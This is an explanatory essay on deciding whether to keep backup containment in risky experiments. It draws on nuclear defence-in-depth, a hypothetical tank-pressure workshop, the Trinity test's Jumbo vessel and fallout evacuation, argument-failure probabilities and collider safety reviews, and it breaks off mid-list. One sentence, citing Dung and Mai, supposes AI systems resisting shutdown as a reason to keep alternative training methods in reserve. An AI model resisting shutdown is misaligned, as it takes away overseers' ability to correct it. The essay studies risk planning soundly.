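# Deciding whether to keep or drop backup containment in a high-risk experiment

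## What backup containment is and when planners consider dropping it

Backup containment is a safety measure that keeps material, organisms or a computer system inside a boundary after the first safeguard has failed. A familiar example is the building around a nuclear reactor. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), lists four barriers between the radioactive material in a water-cooled reactor and the outside world: the fuel itself, the cladding around it, the boundary of the coolant system and the containment building. The building's role is to hold radioactive material that leaks through the first three barriers, which contain it during normal operation.

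Backup containment is a contingency measure, meaning a safety measure that matters only if a specified bad outcome occurs. A car's airbag is a contingency measure, unlike its brakes, which matter on every journey. Planners pay for contingency measures all the time and rarely see them do anything, so the measures soon look like waste when planners are confident that the bad outcome won't occur. Some of them are waste, but it is hard to tell which before the experiment.

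### Four kinds of contingency measure

Containment holds in something harmful, as a drip tray does under a water heater or a reactor building does at a nuclear power station. The idea goes back at least to 1957, when the predecessor of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, argued that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless two further lines of defence also failed (NRC, 2016). The boundary can also be digital. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls that should keep AI workloads off the internet even if an attacker compromises one workload or supporting service.

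Recovery means getting back something valuable that a failure would otherwise destroy or scatter. Keeping a second copy of family photographs is an everyday example. A technical example comes from the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear detonation. Fissile material was scarce, and General Leslie Groves, who led the American bomb programme, had to consider the possibility of a fizzle, a nuclear test in which the explosives fire but produce little or no nuclear explosion. Seyl (2025) writes in *Engineering against the clock* that Groves allowed planning to go ahead only if scientists would be able to retrieve the remnants of a failed device and reuse the material.

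Evacuation moves people away from the harm. The off-site emergency plan for a nuclear power station includes it, and INSAG expects the authorities to be ready to apply sheltering, evacuation and food controls within a specified time.

Shutdown stops the harmful process, as a household circuit breaker does when a fault draws too much current. The wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, had a backup to the backup shutdown system, called the "last ditch" safety device. According to the NRC's *Defense in Depth*, an essay by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, it would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives.

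One object can serve two of these purposes. A vessel strong enough to contain an explosion also keeps the debris in one place for recovery. Planners who no longer need the debris may forget that they were also relying on the vessel to contain the explosion.

### Active, on standby or abandoned

A measure is active when it is in place and will work without any further decision, like an airbag. It is on standby when it is not installed or active but people can still bring it into use in time. It is abandoned when they no longer can. Most disputes about standby are over what counts as "in time". A portable pump twenty minutes away is a standby measure against a flood that takes two hours to reach the cellar, but not against a burst main that fills the cellar in ten minutes.

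A backup system can be described as ready when it is not. The IAEA notes in its glossary of nuclear safety and security terms that a fault in a backup system may not show until someone tests or needs it. Emergency organisations therefore hold periodic exercises.

A reserve can also be a method. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) argue for keeping some techniques for making AI systems safe in reserve, because if AI systems came to resist shutdown, developers would benefit from having another training approach to switch to. By the definition above, that approach is on standby only if developers could switch to it before the resistance did damage.

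Sometimes a team has to switch off an active measure temporarily, for repairs or because the experiment requires it. A compensatory measure is a safeguard used until the active measure is back on, such as a guard who patrols a building for fire while plumbers work on the sprinklers.

### Three situations that look alike

A confident forecast may lead planners to reconsider a contingency measure in three cases. The outcome the measure guards against may now look very unlikely. The outcome may look certain, but the measure can still handle it, so the backup becomes the main safeguard. Or the outcome may be too severe for the measure to handle if it happens. Each case calls for its own decision, for reasons a hypothetical workshop can illustrate.

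Engineers pump gas into a new steel tank until it reaches 200 bar, about two hundred times atmospheric pressure, to see whether it holds. They test it in a concrete pit with a heavy lid, which together will stop the fragments if the tank bursts. The lid costs £1,000 a test in crane hire and blocks the view of the high-speed cameras. A burst with the lid off would do £500,000 of damage.

Suppose a new calculation puts the chance of a burst at one in 10,000. The break-even probability is the chance of a bad outcome at which a safety measure is worth exactly what it costs. Ignoring the lost film, this is the lid's £1,000 cost divided by the £500,000 loss it would prevent, or one in 500. A burst looks far less likely than that, so the planners should drop the lid.

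But someone may have entered the strength of the wrong steel. That would be an argument failure, meaning that the reasoning behind a risk estimate is wrong, so its number no longer applies. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that this matters most for rare events, because an expert's figure gives the probability of the event only if the argument is sound, and the chance of a flaw in the argument may be much larger than that figure. Whether to keep the lid therefore depends on how far the engineers can trust the forecast. If they allow a one in 100 chance of this mistake, and a tank of the weaker steel would burst half the time, the chance of a burst is about one in 200, and they keep the lid.

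Suppose instead that an X-ray shows a crack in a weld. The tank will burst at about 150 bar, and the engineers want to go ahead and record the exact pressure at which it fails. The pit can withstand the burst. The lid should clearly stay on, but that is not enough, because the tank wall is no longer a safeguard and the pit has no backup. The engineers need to inspect the concrete, find out whether its rating comes from a test or a guess, and arrange a new backup, perhaps by clearing the building. They could also repair the weld. INSAG's reason for giving prevention priority applies here. Equipment generally performs worse outside its normal state, so measures that limit an accident tend to be less effective and less predictable than measures that prevent one.

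In the last version, a customer sends a tank ten times as large. A burst would break the pit and throw concrete as well as steel. The engineers are right that the lid would not help, but they would be wrong to save the £1,000 and carry on, because the pit was what made a burst tolerable. They now have to decide whether to use a smaller tank, test with water (which stores far less energy under pressure than gas), move to a remote site, or not run the test at all. The pit may still be worth having for lesser failures, such as a valve flying off.

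Planners might write "lid not needed" in the file because they expect the tank to hold, or because a failure of the tank would blow the lid off too. If they record only that conclusion, readers can't tell which reason they had.

### Defence in depth and common-cause failure

The lid is one safeguard among several, and its value depends on the others. Defence in depth is the use of several independent safeguards so that no single failure leads to disaster. The term comes from the deep trench systems of the First World War, as the NRC's historian relates, and nuclear engineers took it over for reactors. INSAG sorts a power station's safeguards into five levels:

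1. sound design and construction, to prevent abnormal operation
2. control and monitoring systems, to catch deviations
3. safety systems, for the accidents that the designers planned for
4. accident management, for severe accidents beyond those
5. off-site emergency response, for a significant release of radioactive material

Should one level fail, the next comes into play.

INSAG holds that having several layers of protection does not justify running a plant without one of them. It also considers dismissing the off-site emergency plan inconsistent with defence in depth, even where engineers expect the earlier levels to limit a severe accident.

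INSAG's 2024 supplement on small modular reactors is more flexible. A core melt in the usual sense may be impossible in some of these designs, and INSAG accepts that their designers may be able to show convincingly, through in-depth analysis, that the fourth-level measures against a melt do not apply. It does not extend this reasoning to emergency response, which has "to provide for the unexpected", though emergency measures may be scaled down to match the plant's hazard. Under this approach, a good forecast can justify a smaller last layer, but whoever wants to omit something must justify the omission.

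The value of backup containment depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Dung and Mai compare a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred with ten that each fail one time in ten. The risk that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together, which is worse than the single safeguard. Most real systems lie somewhere between. If the ten are independent except for a shared fault that has a one in a thousand chance of disabling them all, the risk is about one in a thousand. That is ten million times the risk with full independence, and adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would hardly change it.

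Such a shared fault produces a common-cause failure, in which one fault or mistaken assumption defeats several safeguards at once. The IAEA lists design deficiencies, manufacturing defects, maintenance errors and natural events as example causes. INSAG pays special attention to fire, flood and earthquake because they can start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. In the workshop, a pressure gauge that reads much too low would be enough to cause one. The engineers would unknowingly overfill the tank, and the burst could exceed what the pit can hold.

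Designers guard against common-cause failures by keeping safeguards physically apart and building them on different principles, so that they do not share a flaw. Calculation helps less, because common-cause effects are among the aspects of safety that INSAG considers difficult to assess with probabilities. A very small estimated probability that many layers will fail together therefore deserves suspicion.

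A forecast can be a common cause too. If the engineers leave the lid off because they calculated that the tank would hold, one wrong strength figure accounts for both the burst and the missing lid. The lid would have protected them against such a mistake.

### Why an experiment differs from routine operation

Rules such as INSAG's come from power stations, whose operators build up years of records on the same pumps and valves. A new experiment has little or no failure history. At Trinity, as Seyl explains, only a full-scale shot could reveal whether the designers had found every flaw, so the best evidence about the risk would arrive too late to inform the decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 essay on risk that compares AI with Challenger, the space shuttle lost after launch in 1986, similarly notes that there were no large statistical trials to draw on for the shuttle. It adds that people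 who manage risks commonly have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement.

When an activity has little track record, planners can offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the activity is safe enough in stated conditions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that developers in aviation and medical devices have to make one, but warns that a safety case may cover only some of the risks. The practice is newer in the training of advanced AI, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

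Backup containment can also spoil the results that an experiment is run to get. If the Trinity device had exploded inside Jumbo, the huge steel vessel meant to catch its debris, the walls would have distorted the explosion so badly that most of the measurements would have been useless. Power stations don't have this problem, because they generate the same electricity with or without a containment building. The people who most want an experiment's results are also often the ones who forecast its risks.

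Finally, planners can postpone an experiment. Ord and colleagues observe that if the fears about particle colliders were justified, people could avoid the risk by not turning the machines on. A city cannot so easily shut down a power station it depends on. AI developers have already delayed training over such concerns. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning (RL) run, a stage of training in which a model acts, receives a score and changes towards higher scores. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports a later delay of at least six weeks at Anthropic. Delay has drawbacks, and they were serious at Trinity, in wartime. But planners who consider only whether to keep or drop the backup are assuming that the experiment must go ahead on schedule.

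Planners therefore start by listing the possible outcomes and what the measure does in each. They then test the forecast and weigh what the measure prevents against its drawbacks. They separately consider accidents that would defeat the containment and experiments that require switching off a safeguard. As evidence arrives, they relax the measures in stages, with rules for pausing and resuming. They also plan for harm that stopping alone may not prevent. They write down their reasoning and have other people challenge it.

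## List the possible outcomes and what the measure does in each: the Trinity test of 1945

Planners debating a contingency measure tend to discuss the outcome they expect, so the first step is to list the other outcomes too and note what the measure would do in each. The Trinity test is a useful example because its director, the Harvard physicist Kenneth Bainbridge, recorded in *Trinity* (1976) what Jumbo, the test's largest contingency measure, would have done at several sizes of explosion. Jumbo was a steel vessel for recovering the plutonium if the device failed. The planners stopped relying on it four months before the test, but they kept an evacuation force, although the laboratory's director did not expect anyone to need it.

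### Why General Groves wanted the plutonium back

The Trinity device held about 6 kilograms of plutonium inside a large ball of conventional explosive. The explosive was supposed to crush the plutonium from all sides at once, starting a runaway nuclear chain reaction. If the chain reaction fizzled, the blast would scatter the plutonium across the desert.

General Groves could not accept that in early 1944, because Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had barely enough plutonium for its essential experiments and little prospect of more, according to a later laboratory history that shares Bainbridge's title, *Trinity*. The National Park Service's *The Concrete Bowl* puts the cost of the project's plutonium at $390 million by the end of 1945 and estimates that the test would use half the world's supply.

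Groves also had political worries, according to Invention & Technology's *A Few Words About This Picture*. The reactors that were to make the plutonium were still under construction, and nobody could tell him how much they would produce or how much each bomb would need. He had faced hostile congressional committees before, and he imagined telling Congress that he had used up all the plutonium on a failed test. He opposed any test until March 1944, when J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, promised a reliable way to recover the plutonium.

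The scientists wanted a test because they feared the same outcome. Bainbridge writes that no one was content to try the device for the first time over enemy territory, where the enemy could recover a large amount of plutonium from a dud.

### Jumbo, sand and water

The Jumbo container was designed to withstand the blast from roughly 5,000 pounds of conventional explosive and keep the plutonium inside. It was not designed to hold a nuclear explosion. Oppenheimer told Groves as early as March 1944 that a nuclear reaction would almost certainly shatter it.

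Even the limited job was hard because, as Morgan's paper *The Origins of Blast-Loaded Vessels* explains, engineers had no data on confining a blast of that size. The best early steel vessels held only about half the planned charge. Roy Carlson, a civil engineer, then analyzed the problem in terms of how the walls would move rather than their static strength. He and his colleague Robert Henderson proposed a steel cylinder with rounded ends and many layers of tensioned steel around it, so that the blast's energy would go into pushing the heavy walls outwards. Small-scale models, which the team called Jumbinos, showed that the design could work. Several manufacturers refused the order before Babcock & Wilcox accepted it in August 1944. The finished vessel weighed 214 tons and measured 25 feet by 10 feet inside, with walls more than a foot thick.

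Published figures for Jumbo's cost differ widely. Seyl, the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The Trinity Test Site* (2020) and Gibson's *Containing solutions* (2023) all give $12 million. According to Invention & Technology, that sum covered both building and moving the vessel, and was 0.6 per cent of the bomb project's total cost. Brookings' *Moving Jumbo at the Trinity Test Site* gives $142 million. This is probably the same sum in later dollars, so $12 million is the figure to compare with other wartime costs.

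The laboratory also studied using sand or water to contain the blast. In the sand method, workers would bury the bomb under a large pile. Setting the bomb in a cone-shaped pit, filling the pit with sand and heaping more on top would halve the sand needed, but would still take 15,000 pounds for every pound of explosive, or 37,500 US tons for a 5,000-pound charge. The water method needed far less material. The bomb would hang in an air space inside a tank, and the water would weigh 50 to 100 times as much as the explosive, or about 125 to 250 tons, which is close to the weight of Jumbo.

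Bainbridge's colleagues studied the water method in detail because it was the only one that might recover uranium-235 from another possible design. Water seemed likely to keep the core from burning or mixing with other material. But sand and water, like Jumbo, would have spoiled the measurements.

### The outcome table

The table below sorts the outcomes by yield, the energy of the nuclear explosion in tons of TNT. The entries on Jumbo come mainly from Bainbridge's report, and the entry on falling iron comes from Invention & Technology.

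| Outcome | With the bomb inside Jumbo | With the bomb in the open |
|---|---|---|
| Complete fizzle: only the conventional explosive goes off | The vessel holds the blast and the plutonium. Chemists can recover the plutonium, but without added boron the debris could start a growing chain reaction. | The blast scatters about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The instruments may help to show what went wrong. |
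| Less than 100 tons | Bainbridge gives no result. The designers allowed only for the conventional explosive, so planners should assume that the vessel may burst. | The blast scatters plutonium. The instruments record a weak explosion. |
| 100 to 300 tons | Steel fragments endanger people, equipment and the cables to the gauges. They also carry off an unknown share of the energy, which makes the yield hard to measure. | There are no fragments from a vessel. |
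| 300 to 500 tons | Bainbridge gives no separate result. Planners should assume that fragments remain a danger. | There are no fragments from a vessel. |
| More than 500 tons | The steel vaporises and later burns, which distorts the pressure readings. Radioactive iron falls back to the ground about a quarter of a mile away. | The instruments record the blast in conditions closer to those of combat. |
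| A successful explosion drops fallout on homes | Jumbo offers no protection. | The planners need another measure. |

The table needs a new row wherever the measure's effect changes. Yields of 200 tons and 600 tons need separate rows because Jumbo would become flying steel at 200 tons and vaporise at 600, even though a physicist might see no important difference between two such poor results for the bomb. A gap in the evidence also needs its own row, because planners will otherwise fill it with whatever they would like to be true.

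Jumbo helps in only one row, the complete fizzle. At a yield of a few hundred tons, it makes a disappointing test more dangerous. In April 1946, soldiers set off eight 500-pound bombs at the bottom of Jumbo. Both ends blew off, and a piece weighing more than 15 tons landed 750 feet away. Jumbo's designers protested that they had built it for a charge hanging in the centre, and Morgan adds, in Gibson's account, that the soldiers had not sealed it correctly. An entry of "contained" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the conditions under which the containment works.

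The boron entry shows why it helps to consider what happens after the measure succeeds. If the bomb had fizzled and Jumbo had contained the blast as planned, steam inside it would have condensed around the scattered plutonium. Water slows neutrons and steel walls reflect them, and both effects make a chain reaction easier to sustain. The recovery crew could therefore have faced an accidental chain reaction, a risk that boron reduces by absorbing neutrons.

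### Four reasons for giving up recovery

The planners abandoned all the recovery methods in March 1945. Bainbridge explains that the production plants were now expected to produce more plutonium, so losing one bomb's worth mattered less. CDC's *The Trinity Test*, a draft history for the US public health agency, adds that there would be enough for a second test. Confidence in the bomb had also grown, so the outcome in the top row of the table seemed less likely.

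Bainbridge describes the scientists' growing protests over lost data as a major factor in the decision. Measuring the blast was one of the test's main purposes, because the military wanted to know how to get the greatest effect from the bomb in combat. Harry Allen, who worked at wartime Los Alamos, recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* that his colleagues concluded Jumbo would do "more harm than good".

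The remaining reason was time. A test with Jumbo and a test in the open needed different arrangements, and by March the two sets of plans were interfering with each other. Detonator problems had pulled most of the test staff onto other work between August 1944 and the end of February. If the planners had tried to prepare for both versions, neither would have been ready on schedule.

Only one of these reasons, the growing confidence in the bomb, was a forecast about whether it would work. If that confidence had been misplaced, the other reasons would still have held: more plutonium was on the way, containment would have spoiled the data, and there was too little time. The decision was therefore less exposed to an argument failure than if the planners had relied only on their confidence that the bomb would work.

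None of the four reasons addresses the hazard from the plutonium, which the White Sands museum describes as dangerous as well as scarce. In a fizzle without Jumbo, the blast would have spread all of it over the surrounding land. A planner working through the top row would have had to ask who might breathe the dust and how to clean it up. More plutonium from the factories meant the lost material could be replaced, but it would not have reduced the contamination.

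### What standby preserved

The decision in March did not fully rule out using Jumbo. Seyl reports that Oppenheimer told everyone that month to prepare on the assumption that they would not use it. The manufacturer still shipped it in April, and Invention & Technology dates the official decision to 15 May. On 11 June, Bainbridge wrote to Norris Bradbury, who was in charge of bomb assembly, that Jumbo was "a silent partner in all our plans and is not yet dead". The staff had to continue preparing for its use until Oppenheimer told them to forget it for the first shot.

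The containment vessel, Jumbo, was on standby and might still have been used in the first test. Ptak (2015), a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes a document dated two days after the test. According to it, the planners were going to put the bomb in Jumbo if, when the time came, they expected little or no nuclear explosion. Jumbo might also have been used in a second test if the first one fizzled, which CDC gives as the reason for putting it up near the test site.

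Jumbo was a real backup for a second test. Crews erected it on its own tower 800 yards from the bomb. (The later laboratory history gives 800 feet, but Invention & Technology gives half a mile, which supports Bainbridge's 800 yards.) The nuclear explosion blew down the tower but left the vessel undamaged, so it would surely have survived a fizzle at that distance.

Jumbo was a much weaker standby for the first test. Crews erected it only a week or two beforehand. To use it, they would have had to move either the 214-ton steel vessel to the bomb or the bomb to the vessel, then rearrange instruments set out for an open-air explosion.

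On 14 July, two days before the test, the physicist Edward Creutz set off a copy of the device that contained no plutonium. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), a history from Los Alamos, reports that the first results seemed to show an implosion too weak to drive a runaway chain reaction. This news could have revived the plan to use Jumbo. Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, reviewed the data within hours and concluded that the bomb would most likely work.

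If Bethe had confirmed the bad news, the planners would have had to postpone the test to use Jumbo, but Groves had ordered them to fire on 16 July. President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether he had a bomb. Jumbo was on standby for a delayed or second test, but probably not for a test on that date.

Planners who put a measure on standby should therefore add to its table entry the last day they could bring it back without delaying the experiment. For Jumbo, that day had probably passed well before the memo of 11 June.

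### A yield about five times the forecast

On 10 July the planners put the most probable yield at 4,000 tons, in a range from 100 to 10,000. The official yield is 21,000 tons, about five times the forecast and twice the top of the range. The first chemical analysis of the debris gave 18,600 tons, and the most recent Los Alamos estimate, according to Carr, is 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000. Theorists at the laboratory had come closer, predicting 5,000 to 10,000 tons. Forecasts for later nuclear tests were also wrong.

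The error in the predicted yield made no difference to the decision about Jumbo, because the steel would have vaporised at 4,000 tons as well as at 21,000. It would also have vaporised at 800 tons, had the error been equally large in the other direction. At the bottom of the planners' range, the vessel would have thrown fragments at people and equipment. Leaving it out was therefore safer throughout the range, and could have been the wrong choice only if the bomb had fizzled with a yield below that range.

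The error mattered elsewhere, as the explosion wrecked many instruments and overloaded the gamma-ray detectors. It also created about five times as much radioactive material as the forecast implied, since the quantity of fission products rises with the yield. Bainbridge writes that the precautions for people and structures allowed for yields well above the forecast range. Planners can use a much wider range of outcomes for protecting people than for setting their instruments.

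### The measure that stayed in force

Until a few weeks before the test, fallout seemed a minor problem. Groves refused to warn nearby ranchers and townspeople. New calculations, ready shortly before 23 June, were more worrying, though the scientists argued over whether the assumptions were too pessimistic. About three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer still wrote that even under the most extreme assumptions, no community would receive a serious dose. He expected no measurable exposure for anyone outside the area the project controlled.

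Planning for an evacuation went ahead anyway. Carr describes a detachment of 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles, 500 gallons of drinking water and rations (the CDC gives 160 soldiers). The base camp could house 450 people. Army agents under Major T. O. Palmer searched the countryside to map everyone living within 40 miles. Monitors waited in cars with radiation meters, and only their leader, the physicist Joseph Hoffman, had authority to order an evacuation. The army also had a press release ready that blamed any evacuation on gas shells in an exploded ammunition store.

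Two days before the test, the project's doctors agreed to limit public exposure to 75 roentgens over two weeks and 15 roentgens an hour at the peak. The roentgen was the usual unit of radiation exposure at the time. Carr gives the present limit for a US Department of Energy worker as about 5 roentgens a year.

The planners kept the soldiers and trucks even as they grew more confident that the bomb would work, because these guarded against a different outcome from Jumbo. Jumbo was meant for a fizzle, so the case for it weakened as a fizzle became less likely. But a working bomb would produce fallout, so the same confidence strengthened the case for being able to move people. A forecast is a reason to drop a contingency measure only if it implies that the outcome the measure guards against is less likely.

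Evacuation also had practical advantages. The trucks did not disturb the instruments, and Hoffman could wait for readings before deciding whether to evacuate people, whereas the army had to decide whether to put the bomb inside Jumbo before the explosion. Groves also wanted the countryside monitored because good records would help the army defend itself against claims for damages. Measures that didn't interfere with other work were generally easier to adopt, such as piling a truckload of mattresses under the bomb in case it fell.

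### Fallout and the family missing from the map

The device went off at about 5:30 a.m. on 16 July. For the first half hour the monitors thought the cloud was moving north-west, and most of the evacuation detachment was waiting on that side, but the heaviest fallout landed to the north-east.

At 8:30, in a canyon about 20 miles from the explosion that the scientists named Hot Canyon, a monitor measured about 20 roentgens an hour, above the agreed peak limit. Shortly before 9:00, the readings were 3.3 in the hamlet of Bingham and 6.5 about four miles to its east. A monitor there called the higher reading dangerously close to the evacuation limit. A courier took a message to base camp that the projected total doses had reached 90 per cent of the permitted amount.

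No order to evacuate followed. According to Carr, this was because the high readings were in "uninhabited areas", and the exposure rates fell as the dust dispersed and settled. The army dismissed the evacuation detachment at 1:00 in the afternoon. A few hours later, a recording meter in the town of Carrizozo went off its scale. Officials considered evacuating the town, although the army had already dismissed the detachment. They waited for more readings, which soon dropped to about 1.5 thousandths of a roentgen an hour.

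On 17 July two of the project's doctors, Louis Hempelmann and Hymer Friedell, went to look into the high radiation around Hot Canyon. They found an adobe house out of sight of the road, about a mile from where the monitors had taken the highest readings. A couple named Ratliff lived there with their young grandson. Neither the Ratliffs nor a second ranch nearby appeared on Palmer's map. The doctors decided that the radiation at the house that day was too low to require a hasty evacuation.

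The army had evacuation trucks on the day of the test, but evacuation was not available to the Ratliffs because nobody in charge of the trucks knew about the family. A fuller outcome table would have had separate rows for fallout on a household that the army had mapped and fallout on one that it had missed. The second row would have given the army a reason to check the houses around any high reading before dismissing the soldiers.

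Carr and CDC judge the decision differently. Scientists at the time estimated that the Ratliffs received 47 roentgens in the first two weeks. Carr cites 49.4 roentgens over six weeks and considers the dose notable but far below the limit of 75. CDC objects that some measured and projected exposures exceeded the limits, and that the soldiers, shelters and cover story were available. It blames the decision on pressure to keep the test secret and avoid legal claims.

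Much of the disagreement comes from their focus on different places. The peak rate in Hot Canyon was above its limit, and a person there without the shelter of a house would have received an estimated 100 roentgens over two weeks. The estimate for the Ratliffs' home was below 75, but no record exists of the radiation there on the day of the test, when it would have been strongest. The limit was also generous. The laboratory's everyday standard for its own workers was 0.1 roentgens a day, or 1.4 roentgens over two weeks, about a thirty-third of what the Ratliffs received.

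### What later fallout studies found

Oppenheimer wrongly expected that nobody outside the controlled area would be measurably exposed. The project had sent radiation-sensitive film to dozens of post offices, and five recorded more than 0.1 roentgens. The highest reading was 6.3. Cattle grazing in the fallout suffered burns and lost hair from their backs, and the army bought 75 of them. Fallout also reached a river in Indiana, where a paper mill used the water to make cardboard that later spotted Kodak's photographic film.

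The early dose estimates covered only radiation from outside the body. The Ratliffs drank rainwater from their roof, and it rained on the night after the test, but no one measured how much radioactive material they swallowed or breathed in. CDC concludes that such internal doses could have posed significant health risks to people nearby, and that every evaluation published before its own left them out. It also calculates that, although the test succeeded, about 4.8 of the 6 kilograms of plutonium that Jumbo was meant to save did not undergo fission and ended up in the environment.

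Researchers returned to the area repeatedly from 1947 onwards, but the gaps in the original measurements remained. In 2020 the US National Cancer Institute published six papers on the cancer risk from Trinity's fallout. Carr reports their conclusion that the doses and the number of resulting cancers are too uncertain to estimate firmly. Hempelmann acknowledged in 1986 that "a few people were probably overexposed", though neither they nor the project could prove it.

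Soon after the test, Groves judged the site too small for another explosion of that size, except under very special conditions. For future tests he wanted a site with no population for at least 150 miles around, compared with about 15 miles at Trinity.

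## Test how far the forecast can be trusted

A table of outcomes is more useful when each row has a probability. For a rare accident, though, planners also have to allow for the chance that the argument behind the probability is wrong, through an error like the mix-up over the steel in the workshop.

### The formula for argument failure

Ord and colleagues put this into a formula. Let X be the bad outcome, and let A mean that the argument behind the risk estimate is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the probability of X is the sum of two parts:

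P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X if A is true, this gives:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

An expert's report supplies only P(X|A). The planners have to estimate the rest themselves, since no argument can fully allow for its own failure.

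Suppose a model gives a one in a billion chance of an accident. The planners think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument behind the model is wrong, and that if it is, the chance of an accident is one in 100.

- If the argument is sound, it contributes 0.999 × one in a billion, or almost exactly one in a billion.
- If the argument is wrong, it contributes one in 1,000 × one in 100, or one in 100,000.

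The total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the model's figure. Refining the model until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total. Claiming that the accident is impossible would hardly change it either, because that sets P(X|A) to zero but does not affect the larger term. The total falls substantially only if the planners find reasons to trust the argument more or to think an accident unlikely even if the argument fails.

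Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 for P(X|not A) in their own example and get a total of just over one in a million. The tenfold gap between the two answers comes from P(X|not A), which nobody can measure. The formula therefore gives a rough estimate of the risk at best, but that is enough to rule out planning on a risk of one in a billion.

If the calculated risk were 10 per cent, allowing for a possible flaw in the argument might raise it only to 10.001 per cent, and no planner would act differently.

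One objection is that a mistake could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for estimates in the middle of the range, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems equally likely to end in disaster and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper, and find that even a 10 per cent chance that they are right would raise their one-in-a-billion estimate about a hundredfold.

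### How often arguments are wrong

Nobody has reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues looked at errors in other kinds of work. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. Cokol and colleagues (2007) used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues conclude that one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess.

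The paper gives several reasons to doubt these figures. Physicists may make fewer errors than biomedical researchers. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check it, though probably not many orders of magnitude better. Some retractions are for misconduct, although 62 per cent of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest mistakes. But many flawed papers are never retracted, so the retraction rate probably understates the rate of serious flaws.

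A small slip, such as a rounding error, rarely turns a safe experiment into a dangerous one. Planners who count every slip as a failed argument should therefore choose a lower value for P(X|not A). One in 1,000 is a starting point, to be adjusted for how long the argument is and how much it has been checked.

It also helps to know where the mistake might be. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations, all of which must be good enough for the argument to hold. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was flawed because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats rock. A model fails when it omits something the theory could have covered. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

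To work out how sure they should be of the argument, planners can multiply their confidence in each of its parts. If they are 99.9 per cent sure of the theory, 99 per cent sure of the model given the theory, and 99.5 per cent sure of the calculations, they should be about 98.4 per cent sure of the argument. Most of the remaining doubt is about the model, so checking the arithmetic again would do little to reduce it.

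### Collider reviews, where the argument was the only safeguard

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision might destroy the Earth. It might tip space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. It might create a strangelet, a speck of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet. No vessel could have contained any of these, and people would have had nowhere to go, so safety depended entirely on the argument that collisions would not produce them.

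RHIC's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, began with theory. A strangelet small enough for a collider to make would probably not be stable enough to do harm, and a positively charged one would pose no threat. Collisions between heavy ions also seemed a poor way to make strangelets. The reviewers considered these reasons sufficient but added evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without converting it into strange matter. They also collide in interstellar space, and any strangelets produced there would end up in the clouds that form new stars.

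Dar, De Rújula and colleagues (1999) used the evidence from space to estimate the risk at less than two in a billion per year of running RHIC. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) found a flaw in the safety argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare survival is, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Experts had missed an important flaw, but their conclusion still held. This is a reason to take seriously P(not A), the chance that a safety argument is flawed, and a reminder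 that P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if it is, may be small.

Most of the concern about the LHC was over black holes. CERN's 2003 safety study relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal critique. Physicists had suggested using colliders to test that theory, so critics asked what would happen if it was wrong.

CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group replied in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). The group still expected any black hole to evaporate before it reached the detector walls, but it also considered what would happen if one didn't. Some cosmic rays strike the atmosphere with more energy than the LHC produces. If such collisions made stable black holes, some would have stopped inside the Earth or other bodies in space, yet those bodies still exist.

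The detailed work was by Giddings and Mangano (2008), who combined three arguments:

1. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate quickly.
2. If they don't evaporate, black holes from colliders could be dangerous while those from cosmic rays were harmless only if they quickly lost their electric charge. Current physics suggests that they couldn't.
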